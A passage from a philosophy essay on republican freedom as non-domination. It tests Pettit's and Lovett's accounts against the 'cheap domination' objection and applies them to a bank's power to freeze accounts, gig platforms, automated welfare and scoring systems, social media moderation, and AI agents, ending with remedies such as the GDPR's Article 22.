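So cheap exit doesn't merely make the company's power more tolerable. It makes the company's threats weaker.

Being able to leave easily gives the woman little protection against interference without warning. If the company freezes the account overnight, it hardly helps that she could have left the day before. Easy exit doesn't protect her against deception either, because she won't leave over a lie she hasn't noticed. In both cases the company has a power that can't be measured by how hard it is to leave, so it is worth asking about exit separately, even if Pansardi is right about threats.

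How hard it is to leave also depends on when one measures it. The woman may be able to open an account elsewhere in ten minutes, but a freeze stops her from moving her money just when she needs to. She also gains less by leaving if every other bank has the same power. The labour republicans of nineteenth-century America made a similar complaint about wage work. A worker could leave any particular employer, but without land or tools of his own he had to find another to make a living.

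Lovett holds in *The Well-Ordered Republic* that people can be dominated even when they have consented to it. The company therefore can't rule out domination by answering that she chose to sign up and accepted the terms of service.

### Which choices, and how much security

Anyone who can reach the last free seat in a café before someone else has some power over where that person sits. Calling this domination would trivialize the term somewhat, but if domination is by definition a loss of freedom, it is hard to see why small choices should be exempt. Pettit responds by distinguishing choices from people. Having any choice dominated may be bad to some degree, but a person is dominated only when the domination reaches their basic liberties. *Freedom in the well ordered republic* (2025), his reply to Lovett's book, makes the related criticism that Lovett concentrates too much on free choices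 and leaves too little room for the free person.

Pettit's 2026 examples of basic liberties include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house, making contracts and getting access to material resources. His 2024 chapter sets two conditions for a basic liberty. Everyone must be able to exercise it at the same time, and it must not lose its appeal when many people do. Driving on whichever side of the road one likes fails the first condition. Addressing a meeting whenever one likes fails the second, since nobody enjoys speaking while everyone else is speaking. In such cases, law and custom have to create a liberty that people can share, such as driving under the rules of the road or speaking in turn.

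The list therefore varies with a society's technology and culture. Losing a bank account is a nuisance in a society where people pay their rent in cash. But if landlords and employers use only bank transfers, someone without an account can hardly manage her own affairs. A company's power to freeze her account then affects several basic liberties at once, while its power to change the colour of its app does not.

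Pettit wants people to have adequate and equal security in these liberties. That security comes mostly from law, which sets out what people may do without punishment, protects them while they do it, and gives them a way to act against anyone who wrongs them. He compares laws to antibodies, which make people immune just by being present, whether or not people know it. But people don't need protection against trivial penalties, and social pressure may sometimes be enough to restrain the powerful if they would clearly lose face by abusing their position.

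Under Pettit's eyeball test, people have adequate security if they can look others in the eye without the fear or deference that someone's power to interfere would justify. A woman who defers to a neighbour because she hopes to win his affection therefore does not fail the test. The test also allows a good deal of inequality. In Pettit's example, everyone may be free to travel under the rules of the road although only a few can afford a chauffeur or a private plane. To apply the test to a company, one can ask whether a customer has good reason to watch what she says about it because of what it could do to her.

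Lovett and Sean Ingham have proposed a different indicator, the ignorability test. Effert illustrates it with a society in which husbands decide whether their wives may take paid work. An employer there who is considering a married woman for a job needs to know what type of husband she has. Where women decide for themselves, some husbands may still want to interfere, but the employer can safely ignore them. Similarly, if the company can freeze the woman's bank account at will, a careful landlord has reason to ask what sort of company it is before accepting her as a tenant, but can ignore the company if the law controls freezes properly. The ignorability test is sometimes easier to apply than the eyeball test, because it is easier to observe what landlords and employers ask about than whether somebody has good reason to be afraid.

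### Five questions for a judge

Someone who has to decide a particular case can turn all this into five questions:

1. Who can interfere?
2. In which choices?
3. Who checks that power?
4. What would it cost the person to leave?
5. What recourse does the person have afterwards?

Pettit and Lovett differ mainly over the third question. Recourse overlaps with it, because a company that expects to lose in court has a reason not to freeze the account at all. But recourse also matters in its own right. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism begins with someone who will "sink or swim" on other people's say-so and has no comeback against them, not even through mutual friends. The form of recourse matters too, because a company that only has to pay modest compensation for a wrongful freeze can still freeze any account it likes.

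The table applies the questions to four versions of the account. All four versions start from the same system, and each of the last three adds one safeguard.

| | Freezing at will | Published rules | Independent appeal | Easy switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can interfere? | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| In which choices? | Paying, saving, and anything that depends on them | The same | The same | The same |
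| Who checks the power? | Nobody | An outside auditor, who enforces the company's own rules | A tribunal that can overturn freezes and unfair rules | Nobody, though customers may leave |
| Cost of leaving | High | High | High | Low, even during a freeze |
| Recourse afterwards | None | A complaint that the company broke its rules | Reversal and compensation | Taking the money elsewhere |

Pettit and Lovett agree that the woman is dominated in the first version. Three kinds of power that Pettit distinguishes in his discussion of the state help show where they disagree. A state has corralling power if it can keep people inside its borders against their will. It has discriminatory power if it can treat individuals as it likes, without having to treat similar cases alike. It has discretionary power if it can impose whatever uniform laws it likes. A company can have much the same powers over its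 customers.

Published rules take away the company's discriminatory power, provided the auditor is effective and the company can't rewrite the rules overnight. But suppose one of the rules is that the company will freeze for thirty days the account of any customer who criticises it in public. The woman and everyone else know the rule. On Lovett's 2010 account she is not dominated, although she can complain that the rule is unfair. On Pettit's account she is dominated, because the company still chooses the rules at its own discretion and its customers have no control over the choice. On Lovett's 2022 account she is dominated too, but only through the company's power to change the rules, so a long notice period or a legal limit on changes would help her. On Pettit's account, whether a legal limit helped would depend on who had set it.

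Independent appeal looks like the best of the safeguards, but much depends on what the tribunal may consider. If it can only check whether the company followed its own rules, it resembles the judges in Lovett's case, who faithfully enforce the privileges of the powerful. The tribunal in the table can also strike down the rules, which would satisfy Lovett's 2010 account even if customers had no influence over the tribunal. On Pettit's account, it matters who the tribunal answers to. A tribunal that the company appoints and pays is a weak check, but customers have some indirect control, as citizens, over one that a democratic legislature sets up. Either way, the tribunal has to decide quickly, because a judgment three months later is little help to a woman whose rent is due on Friday.

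If customers can switch banks easily, the company loses its corralling power but keeps the other two. On Lovett's 2010 account, a customer who can leave at almost no cost is probably not dominated. Pettit would reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, because a freeze that doesn't stop her from moving her money is close to the trivial penalties that nobody needs protection against. Both conclusions assume that she can withdraw her money during a freeze and that there are better banks to move it to. If there are, competition may even restrain the company's choice of rules, since customers can leave over a bad one. Switching doesn't help her if every bank shares the same blacklist.

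The disagreement reverses if the bank belongs to its customers. Suppose they elect the board, vote on the rules for freezing accounts and can challenge any decision. If the arrangement passes Pettit's tough-luck test, he can say that nobody dominates the members who lose a vote. Based on his 2022 reasoning about legislatures, Lovett would say that the majority still dominates the minority to some degree because it can change the rules. He would not conclude that the members should give up voting, since adapting the rules to new circumstances may prevent more domination than the power to change them creates.

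## The objection that everyone is always dominated

If members of a customer-owned bank dominate one another because any majority could change the rules, it is hard to see where domination ends. The woman's neighbours could get together tonight and smash her windows. Nobody expects them to, but for republicans that doesn't settle whether they dominate her. Critics have built on such cases to argue that the republican definition makes everyone unfree:

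1. A person is dominated if another agent has an unchecked power to interfere in her basic liberties, whether or not the agent uses it.
2. The agent's own goodwill or conscience doesn't count as a check.
3. For any person, there is always some individual or group that could interfere in her basic liberties, with only goodwill or conscience to stop it.
4. So everyone is always dominated.

If this is right, domination is useless as a test of harm, from AI or anything else, because everybody could make the same complaint about everybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination". Republicans can't easily give up the second step, since without it the slave of a kind master might count as free, so they have to deny the third step or narrow the first.

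### The giant and the caregiver

Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower anyone in a nearby community but has no wish to, and who lives apart, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates these people without making them less free, and concludes that domination can't be a kind of unfreedom. Republicans give the same reply as they do about the kindly master. But Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that the example can't show that domination is inescapable, because no such giants exist, and if they did, a strong enough state could protect people from them.

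Marilyn Friedman gives a more ordinary example, a caregiver who would never hurt a patient but could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Friedman concludes that people dominate others only when they interfere or try to. On that view, a wife who avoids her husband's violence by flattering him or keeping out of his way is not dominated, yet hers is just the sort of case that republicans set out to explain. They can answer Friedman without giving up this case by pointing to laws against abuse, which put an outside check on the caregiver's power. Where there are no such laws, Pettit accepts that even loving parents dominate their children.

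### People who could gang up

Whatever someone wants to do, some combination of other people could stop her. Keith Dowding called this the coalition problem. Laws are a less obvious protection against such a group, because the people who enforce the laws could join it.

Christian List and Pettit replied in 2011 that a group can dominate only if it is organised as an agent, with shared beliefs and intentions on which it can act. The students in a lecture hall could drive their professor off campus if they all chose to, but they don't dominate him unless they have organised themselves, for instance by agreeing to do it if he gives another surprise quiz.

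Simpson argues that this reply undermines republicans' own view of the democratic state. Pettit says that such a state doesn't dominate its citizens because they could resist it, in the last resort by revolution. But the citizens aren't organised as an agent, and they have no way of settling their disagreements except through the state. Simpson uses the word "team" for people who can act together without that much organisation. For example, holidaymakers on a beach who could form a chain to reach a drowning swimmer have the power to save him, although none of them has it alone. Unorganised citizens who have such a power over the state also have it over any individual, but if they lack it, nothing stops the state from dominating them all.

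Simpson illustrates the threat with a slave who has three masters. No master can interfere with him alone, but any two can together. Suppose one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse. The slave plainly depends on both of them continuing to refuse. Now suppose the eager master becomes benevolent too. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, because it still makes sense for him to keep his masters' favor, and only one master's intentions have changed.

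Niko Kolodny reaches a similar conclusion in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He asks whether you would be encroached on if every other will, including the wills of groups, were set on encroaching on you, and the answer seems to be yes. If any kind of will can dominate, and the possibility of encroachment is enough for domination, then no one can avoid being dominated.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that most groups that could form have no power yet. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully, but none could do it alone. Two neighbours who both want to attack her can't act together until each knows that the other is willing and they can agree on a time and place. Finding out whether a neighbour is willing is risky, since anyone who asks is likely to end up isolated. The jogger therefore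 doesn't need to ingratiate herself with every pair of neighbours.

Some groups already meet these conditions. White customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century might all know that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the rest would back him up. They would dominate the Black customer even if they let him drink his coffee. In his 2022 book, Lovett calls such groups "latent teams", meaning that they have solved the problems of acting together or are just about to. Citizens can be a latent team against an abusive government, because they expect others to support a protest. The same citizens may not be a latent team against a random individual, because someone who tried to raise a mob against that person would more likely be condemned.

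This is a good answer to the claim that domination is everywhere, but it has two drawbacks. One is that reasonable fear no longer shows that someone is dominated. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters might find it very easy to team up, so the slave may have good reason to defer to them. On their account, the masters don't dominate him as a team until they can act as one. They say the eyeball test measures only whether someone has enough protection against a power that already exists.

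The other drawback is that the protection depends partly on people's morals. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. He could fight off one attacker but not several. The villagers have all come to reject caste, and nothing else protects him. The others' refusal to help would be an external obstacle to anyone who wanted to lead an attack, but they would refuse because of their convictions. Lovett and Pettit say that memories of successful protest show citizens how to resist a government, but memories of lynching could also show a mob how to attack.

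Simpson concludes that people's freedom always depends on the civic virtue of those around them. Republicans can fairly answer that the Dalit doesn't depend on any one villager's goodwill the way a slave depends on his master's, but they can't say that institutions alone keep him free.

### Narrowing the power that counts

Another reply is to count only the interference that people can get away with. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests this answer to Friedman, citing Christian List and Laura Valentini. In *Freedom as independence* (2016), List and Valentini define freedom as the "robust absence of relevant constraints on action". "Robust" means the constraints must be absent in a range of possible situations as well as the actual one.

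Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, argue that this definition makes everyone unfree unless it leaves out forbidden interference. Their example is Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. Whether he gets his nap depends on her decision, just as a slave's nap depends on his master's. If the mere possibility of interference is enough to make someone unfree, Mark would be as unfree as the slave. He would also be as unfree as a man whose wife is about to stab him, because he would have no freedom left to lose.

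The obvious difference is that the law lets the master hurt the slave but forbids Mark's wife to hurt Mark. But Carter and Shnayderman point out that the law permits plenty of everyday interference, such as Mark's wife getting into the bathroom before him or his neighbour mowing the lawn while he is trying to sleep. Pettit can reply that these cases hardly affect the basic liberties.

A harder problem is how much risk of punishment is enough to end domination. If any risk is enough, a law that the police almost never enforce could end it, but if punishment must be certain, no state ever could. Republicans need a standard somewhere in between, and "enough to pass the eyeball test" is not very precise. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republican freedom might be possible but that its protection requirement is too vague to settle the question.

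Christopher McCammon narrows the definition of domination. He counts power only if we can justifiably be confident that it lets one person's will replace another's, whatever the victim's motives. An armed robber has such power, and someone who can take the last seat in a café doesn't. This excludes trivial cases, but the giant and the window-smashing neighbours still have this kind of power, so it doesn't show that domination can be escaped. The definition also seems to leave out some power that republicans care about. For example, a brave worker with savings might criticise the government and accept dismissal. His employer can't be confident of silencing him, though she can punish him for speaking.

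Dorothea Gädeke doesn't count power that depends on chance as domination. A mugger who happens to catch someone alone in a park has only an "opportunistic" capacity to interfere, and he doesn't dominate his victim, she argues, unless wider social structures put him in a position of power over the victim. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, uses this distinction to answer Kolodny, since most people who could attack us have no such structural advantage. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny replies that Gädeke's theory is no longer about domination but about social hierarchy, which he thinks is the real complaint. Pettit doesn't use Gädeke's distinction to answer the objection, because he thinks an opportunistic mugger does dominate his victim.

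### Power that someone could soon acquire

Pettit's own reply, in his 2026 paper, depends on a distinction between two meanings of "possible". It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone if it wants to. Or it may be possible *that* an agent with that power will come into existence, or that an existing agent will gain it. The person is dominated only in the first case. In the second, she might become dominated, which should worry her only to the extent that it is likely.

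Pettit therefore answers no to Kolodny's question. Other people might get together and encroach on you, but that doesn't mean anyone is able to do so now. This holds even if each of them would join in, as long as they don't know that the others would too, because on Pettit's account people have a power only if they know they have it.

Pettit's distinction between having the means to interfere and having yet to gain them is clear when the power is a long way off. A company that can freeze the woman's account today dominates her, but the possibility that someone will found such a company in ten years does not. The distinction is harder to apply if the company's software has no freeze function but its engineers could add one in ten minutes if the directors asked. The company still seems to dominate her, just as a man who keeps his gun in a locked drawer still has the power to shoot someone if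 he has the key. Taken literally, the distinction implies that she is not dominated, because the company has yet to gain the means to interfere. But Pettit's requirement that a capacity be more or less ready for use leaves room for saying that she is.

Whether the company can interfere at will depends on who decides whether the missing step happens, not on how long the step takes. If the company needed permission from an independent regulator, it would have no power to freeze the account at will, even if the regulator could sign the form in ten minutes. The same reasoning supports Simpson's verdict about the slave with one eager master. Either of the reluctant masters could cause interference just by saying yes, so each already has power over the slave.

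Pettit's view is less help when all three masters are benevolent. No master can interfere on his own, and until two of them talk, there is no group that could decide to interfere. On this view, no pair of them dominates the slave, although a single conversation could change that. The view is consistent, but it leaves the slave only the hope that the conversation is unlikely.

Some powers could be within almost everyone's reach. If anyone with a credit card could rent software that locks strangers out of their bank accounts, everyone who knew about it would have that power unless something external checked it. Domination would then be widespread but not inevitable, because a state could restrict the software or make the accounts harder to attack.

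### Does only the probability matter?

Kramer and Ian Carter think that republicans should stop distinguishing between kinds of possibility and ask only how likely interference is. Kramer argues that a state can make the rise of someone with oppressive power less likely but can't rule it out, since a faction might always seize the state itself. Pettit can reply that a faction that might seize power doesn't have it yet. But he still needs to explain why an existing power should matter apart from the chance that it will be used.

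Carter and Shnayderman explain that a liberal can already say much about what is wrong with the slave's position. She may be able to speak her mind or keep her master's favour, but she can't do both, so fewer combinations of actions are open to her. She also risks being sold or inherited. She would be virtually as free as anyone else only if her master for some reason didn't free her, yet was extremely unlikely to interfere whatever she did, to sell her or give her away, or to die without having arranged for her release. Carter and Shnayderman call this "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

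Ian Shapiro describes a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he beats up only the Black ones. If domination is just the power to interfere, he dominates the white children equally, which seems to miss what matters most. Carter and Shnayderman make the same point about the Patriot Act, an American law that expanded the government's powers. In their example, Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. The law gives the government the same powers over both, but Musa has far more reason to worry.

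Pettit can say that Musa and the Black children have two grounds for concern, others' power over them and the high probability that it will be used, while Joe and the white children have only the first. That power still matters, since a white child may be safe only until he makes friends with a Black classmate. But anyone who looked only at who has power over whom would rank Joe's complaint equal to Musa's. This counts against the ambitious claim that domination alone tells us which harms are serious, unless the degree of domination somehow includes the probability of interference.

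Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans neglect probability, and their explanation can be put as a formula:

*chance of interference = chance that someone wants to interfere × chance of succeeding if they want to*

Republicans want protections that lower the chance that someone who wanted to interfere would succeed, however unlikely anyone is to want to. Suppose a slave has a kindly master. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will want to hit her, and he would certainly succeed. Her sister is free but has a hostile neighbour. Each year there is a 1 in 10 chance that he will want to hit her, but the law and other people would stop him 99 times out of 100. Both women have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit, so if only probability matters, this risk makes them equally unfree. But if each man decided to attack, the master would be certain to hit the slave, while the neighbour would have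 only a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the sister.

The master's low probability of interfering depends on his own will, which he can change, whereas the sister's protection doesn't depend on her neighbour's will. The power-based ground accounts for this difference, which a forecast that combines the two factors leaves out.

Whether this is persuasive depends partly on how one judges Mark's case. His wife could also raise his risk almost to certainty by deciding to kill him, since the threat of prison deters most people but doesn't stop a determined murderer. Republicans therefore can't demand that nobody be able to interfere. They can say that Mark and his wife are equally vulnerable to each other, and that the law would punish either of them. But equal vulnerability isn't enough. Andreas Schmidt argues that two evenly matched gunslingers in a lawless place dominate each other, because either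 could kill the other at will. Non-domination must therefore depend partly on legal protection, and how much protection it requires is again a matter of degree.

So the power-based ground gives a reason to reduce someone's power, but other reasons can outweigh it. Kramer would often also recommend reducing that power, because he thinks the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. The two views disagree mainly where someone reliable already has the power and taking it away would require large sacrifices.

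## Who holds the power when an AI system decides

Anyone who wants to reduce a power must first find out who holds it. In most of the examples so far this was easy, because a master, an employer or a company decided whether to interfere. But suppose a program gives every customer a fraud score and freezes the accounts with the worst scores, and no employee looks at the woman's bank account. Republicans such as Pettit hold that only agents can dominate. If they are right, the program dominates her only if it is an agent, and the company dominates her only if it can decide what the program does.

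### Three systems and two conditions

Pettit divides agents into two kinds. A plan-making agent works out what to do in whatever situation comes up, as a local council does when it looks for ways to make roads, schools and beaches safer. A plan-taking agent has a ready plan for each of a limited number of situations and only has to recognise which one it is in. His example is a team of lifeguards with one drill for a swimmer caught in a rip current and another for a swimmer with cramp. Both kinds can dominate. The lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. (In earlier work Pettit denied that such teams have a will, so a strict reader of that work would count fewer machines as possible dominators.)

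Dominators must also know they have this power. Pettit wrote both conditions with people and organisations in mind, and whether an AI system meets them depends on the system.

A fixed scoring model, such as one that rates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, turns data into a number, and it keeps doing so in the same way even if its scores stop catching fraud. It is more like a thermometer than a thermostat, which turns the heating on and off to keep a room at 20 degrees. Adding a rule that freezes any account above a certain score makes the model more dangerous but hardly more of an agent, because neither the model nor the rule responds to whether the freeze achieved anything. If anyone dominates the customers, it is whoever can change the rule.

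A delivery platform's dispatch algorithm comes closer to being an agent. It assigns orders to couriers and raises the pay on offer when too few of them are working, so it can keep deliveries moving in both busy and quiet periods, as a plan-taking agent seemingly would. Pettit requires that power-holders be aware of their power, because nobody can use at will a power they don't know about. By that reasoning, the algorithm might count as aware if cutting a courier's pay is among the options it compares. But its designers chose those options and the criteria for comparing them, and the platform can change both at short notice, so it is hard to find any will here other than the platform's.

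Now suppose the company gives an AI agent control of its customers' accounts on Friday evening, tells it to cut fraud losses, and doesn't look at its work until Tuesday. The agent can investigate cases nobody foresaw, draw up plans and drop the ones that fail, which makes it a plan-making agent in Pettit's sense. It may write in its working notes that it could freeze the woman's account, and then decide against it. If being aware of a power only means that a representation of it guides what the agent does, this agent is aware of its power, but if awareness has to be conscious, nobody knows whether the agent has it. Pettit can't easily require every dominator to be conscious, since he thinks companies and states dominate people. He could reply, though, that a company has conscious staff who are aware of its power on its behalf.

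### Through the system or by the system

One view is that people dominate other people through AI systems, however sophisticated the systems become. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, argue that even if software ran a workforce with almost no human help, the morally relevant choice would be the bosses' decision to install it and keep it running. An advantage of this view is that a company can't excuse itself by blaming its software.

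Tracing an AI system's power to the people behind it works less well when those people are gone. Muldoon and Raekstad borrow Blunt's example of a legislator who sets up a regime run by automata and dies soon afterwards. They call this algorithmic domination but decline to say whether only agents can dominate. Under Pettit's conditions, the answer depends on how the automata work. If they make plans, they may themselves dominate the population. If they only apply fixed rules, and nobody alive can change the rules, then nobody dominates anyone, although the population is no better off than it was the day before the legislator died. Some theorists would call this structural domination.

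The other view is that some systems hold power themselves. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) offers a rough test, on which something very likely has power over a person if it can substantially affect her, could act otherwise, and isn't effectively controlled by another agent. Lazar applies a similar idea to chatbots in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). The AI company Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, partly by having a model rank pairs of answers against a written list of principles. The first list drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and it didn't say which principles took priority. The model therefore did much of the interpreting, and the company could not guarantee the result. Lazar thinks that when Claude refuses a user's request, both Anthropic and Claude exercise power over the user. He doesn't infer that Claude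 is conscious or morally responsible.

His argument relies heavily on developers being unable to foresee or control what such a system will decide. Lack of foresight can't be enough to give the system power of its own. If the company froze accounts by lottery, it couldn't foresee whose accounts it would freeze, but the lottery machine would not dominate anybody. Control matters more. An owner who can overrule a manager at any time controls the business without predicting each of the manager's decisions, and a company that watches its AI agent and can stop it is in much the same position. From Friday to Tuesday, though, the company has given up that control, so the case for saying that the agent has power of its own is much stronger.

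The two views are compatible, just as an absentee landlord and his steward may both dominate the tenants. But they call for different remedies. If the company installs a live monitor and an off switch, the agent has less power over the woman. The company's power over her stays the same, and may grow, because it can now direct the agent more precisely. Human control of an AI system therefore doesn't guarantee non-domination, because the humans in control may dominate others through it.

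### Couriers and drivers

Most of those who have applied republican theory to existing systems blame people rather than software. They most often discuss gig work, in which companies hire contractors by the task through an app. Van Doorn (2024) writes in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* that scholars of gig work generally believe platforms have excessive power because algorithms let them control a workforce at scale.

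Muldoon and Raekstad turn this into an argument about domination. Managers have long had the power to withhold information from workers, decide who does which task and how, and reward or punish them for the results. If workers can't control how managers use these powers, the managers dominate them. Algorithms make each power greater, because software can watch every delivery and adjust every offer, which no human supervisor has time to do. So platform workers are more dominated than they would be under human supervision alone. The owners and managers dominate them together, as a group agent. Pettit's awareness condition is met, because managers know they can cut pay and close accounts even if they have never heard of a particular courier.

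The evidence comes from other researchers' interviews and observations. A 2016 study of Uber reported that drivers saw a passenger's average rating before accepting a trip but not the destination, so they couldn't avoid trips that would leave them somewhere inconvenient. A Deliveroo courier described having to follow the app's instructions "to the letter". In another study, drivers whose ratings fell below 4.7 out of 5 feared losing their jobs. Platforms often sent template replies to workers' questions, and they deleted some workers' accounts without warning or any right to contest it. Platforms change their apps often, so some of these details may be out of date, but Uber would still control what drivers see even if it chose to show them the destination.

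Muldoon and Raekstad think the same kind of dispatch software can be part of a dominating relationship in one firm and not in another. For example, CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has software that tracks couriers, matches them with orders and calculates their routes, but the workers own and run the co-operatives. Muldoon and Raekstad concede that managers could come to dominate a co-operative too if the other members stopped taking part in decisions.

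Their argument about pay is less convincing than their evidence about hidden destinations and sudden deletions. They count changes in the pay for a job as interference if workers can't control them. On Pettit's account, a cut in a courier's basic rate would be interference, but a bonus for working in the rain would not. And if every uncontrolled price change were domination, a greengrocer would dominate his customers by raising the price of apples.

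The main objection is that workers can leave. Muldoon and Raekstad acknowledge that some republicans, including Pettit and Robert Taylor, think workers can have considerable control over their work if markets are open and competitive or the state pays everyone a basic income. A courier with three delivery apps on his phone can ignore a bad offer from one of them. Muldoon and Raekstad side with the labour republicans, who reply that he still has to work for somebody. They add that many platform workers are migrants or members of other marginalised groups with less access to secure jobs. Platforms describe their workers as entrepreneurs, but Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025), in *Selling the self*, report that workers' experience is often nothing like that of a flourishing entrepreneur. How much the option to leave protects a courier probably depends on his circumstances. Losing an account matters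 little to a student who delivers pizzas on Sundays, but for someone who supports a family through one app, it amounts to dismissal without a hearing.

### Patients and claimants

Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, thinks that domination by AI extends well beyond platforms, because people can't switch to another benefits office the way a courier may be able to switch apps. People depend on health care, finance, the courts and public administration to exercise their basic liberties. Someone who doesn't get the treatment she needs, for example, may be unable to take a job. When these services rely on AI, the people who build and run the systems make choices that affect everyone's basic liberties. Those affected often can't find out how a system reached its result, and they can't force its developers to listen to them. Maas concludes that the developers and operators have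 arbitrary power over citizens.

Most of her examples are biased systems, which she discusses at more length in her doctoral dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025). One system for predicting patients' health needs consistently scored Black patients too low, so they didn't receive the care they needed. In the Netherlands, a system that helped officials decide on childcare benefits was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks.

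These cases show that AI systems have seriously harmed people, but they are weaker evidence about who had the power to interfere at will. Pettit holds that interference has to be knowing, so if the developers of the health system didn't know that it underrated Black patients, they did not interfere with those patients, even though the patients lost care. Someone who defends the ambitious claim, that domination is the test of serious harm, has to find the domination elsewhere, perhaps in a hospital's power to keep using a score that patients can't challenge.

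The developer is also probably not always the one with power. A hospital can stop using a model it has bought, and the Dutch system only assisted officials, although Maas imagines for simplicity that it decided alone. In both cases the operator seems the more obvious dominator. The developer matters more in Lazar's example of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts in several American jurisdictions have used it in deciding on bail. Its maker had to choose between definitions of fairness, and that choice affected thousands of cases, more than any one judge could. COMPAS itself is only a scoring model and dominates nobody. The power it gives its maker depends on how closely judges follow the scores.

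Maas raises another difficulty for her own argument. She has no children, so the childcare system has never assessed her, but it might one day. If it already dominates her, then almost everyone is subject to systems they may never encounter. If it dominates her only after assessing her, domination seems to become actual interference. Pettit's distinction between a power that exists and one that might come to exist could resolve this. The benefits office gains power over her once she needs the benefit, because it can then refuse her, whether or not it does. Maas instead traces the problem to an economic order that lets companies release new technology with few restrictions, which moves her towards a structural account.

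### Citizens on social media

Aytac argues in *Digital Domination* that social media companies dominate people in their role as citizens, because the companies can interfere with political speech. The argument starts from Pettit's view that citizens can control a state only if they can contest what it does. To contest a policy effectively they need an audience, and much of that audience is now on a few large platforms. The companies that run these platforms can delete a post, rank it so low that hardly anyone sees it, or suspend the account. Citizens have no democratic control over these decisions, and a campaigner who left would lose much of her reach.

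He calls this quasi-public domination, because private firms hold power over public life. A company that lobbies the government is like someone who persuades a slave's master to treat the slave badly, whereas a company that can silence citizens directly is like a second master.

Aytac's clearest evidence is that in 2020 Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted in support of Black Lives Matter. He also cites research linking politicians' visibility on social media to their success in elections and fundraising, which suggests that exclusion harms them. Facebook has set up an Oversight Board that can reverse its content decisions, but Aytac points out that such bodies depend on the company's goodwill. States regulate the platforms, but laws against things like hate speech are vague enough to leave the companies a lot of discretion.

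His second argument is that ranking posts to hold people's attention tends to favour outrage, which makes calm debate harder and so narrows citizens' choice of how to argue with one another. He thinks a feed that made angry argument equally hard would also dominate citizens, because the company would still be choosing for them.

The evidence for this second argument is mixed. Some studies find that feeds surround people with others who agree with them, while others find that the effect is overstated. A 2015 study of Facebook found that users' own choices did more than the ranking to limit their exposure to opposing views. Aytac replies that ranking turns past choices into restrictions, since what someone clicked on last month determines what they can easily find today. But he accepts that, on a sceptical reading of the evidence, the argument covers only some users. If ranking barely changes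 what most people can say or hear, the companies have little power over them in this respect, whether or not that power is checked. The argument about suspended accounts doesn't depend on these studies.

### What would justify automated power

Search engines and social media companies cannot avoid exercising power. A search engine has to put some results above others, and every ranking influences what people find. Lazar therefore asks what would justify such power and proposes three standards. The power must serve a justified purpose. Those who hold it must follow proper procedures, which include treating like cases alike, giving reasons, and allowing people to contest decisions. They must also be the right people to hold it, with authority that comes from those whose lives it shapes.

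Lazar's example of the last standard is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Smartphone apps could warn people who had been near someone infected, but to work well on most phones, the apps needed a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar objects that the companies, and not the health authorities of democratic countries, decided how to weigh privacy against public health, though he doesn't say that they struck the wrong balance.

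Lazar is not a republican, and in *Governing the Algorithmic City* he prefers to speak of negative liberty, social equality and collective self-determination. He thinks eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable, and that the ideal of non-domination combines concerns that are clearer when kept separate. Still, his standard of procedure resembles Lovett's demand for effective public rules, and his standard of authority resembles Pettit's demand that people control the power they live under. A republican could accept both standards and say that power which meets them doesn't dominate.

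The standard of authority is hard to apply to speech. If a private company has no authority to rank political news, giving the job to an elected government would replace *dominium* (private domination) with *imperium* (domination by the state), since governments have their own reasons for wanting criticism to rank low. An independent public body might do better, but whoever appointed its members could influence its rankings.

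### What recourse would change

Maas argues that the explanations people often ask for when they worry about automated decisions are not enough. She imagines a dictator who explains when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They understand him better, but nothing forces him to consider their interests. She thinks inviting citizens to help design an AI system is also not enough if the developers are free to ignore them. Citizens need what she calls "participation teeth", legal powers to make developers take account of what they say. An explanation is most useful to someone who can act on it, such as a claimant who learns that the system has her income wrong and can take the error to a tribunal.

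Whether human review helps depends on who holds the power. If the weekend agent dominates the woman, an employee who can reverse its decisions is an outside check on it. If the company dominates her through the agent, that employee is part of the company, which is then only checking itself. An employee who has thirty seconds for each case and nearly always agrees with the score doesn't restrain either the agent or the company. A quick enough appeal to an independent tribunal that can reverse decisions would restrain both. Switching to another company helps some couriers, but less if they lose a rating built up over years, and it does nothing for someone claiming a state benefit.

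European Union law contains versions of most of these remedies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side of the case and contest the decision. If the company's program froze the woman's account, she could probably use these rights. If the company ignored her, she could go to a data protection authority or a court, both of which are outside the company.

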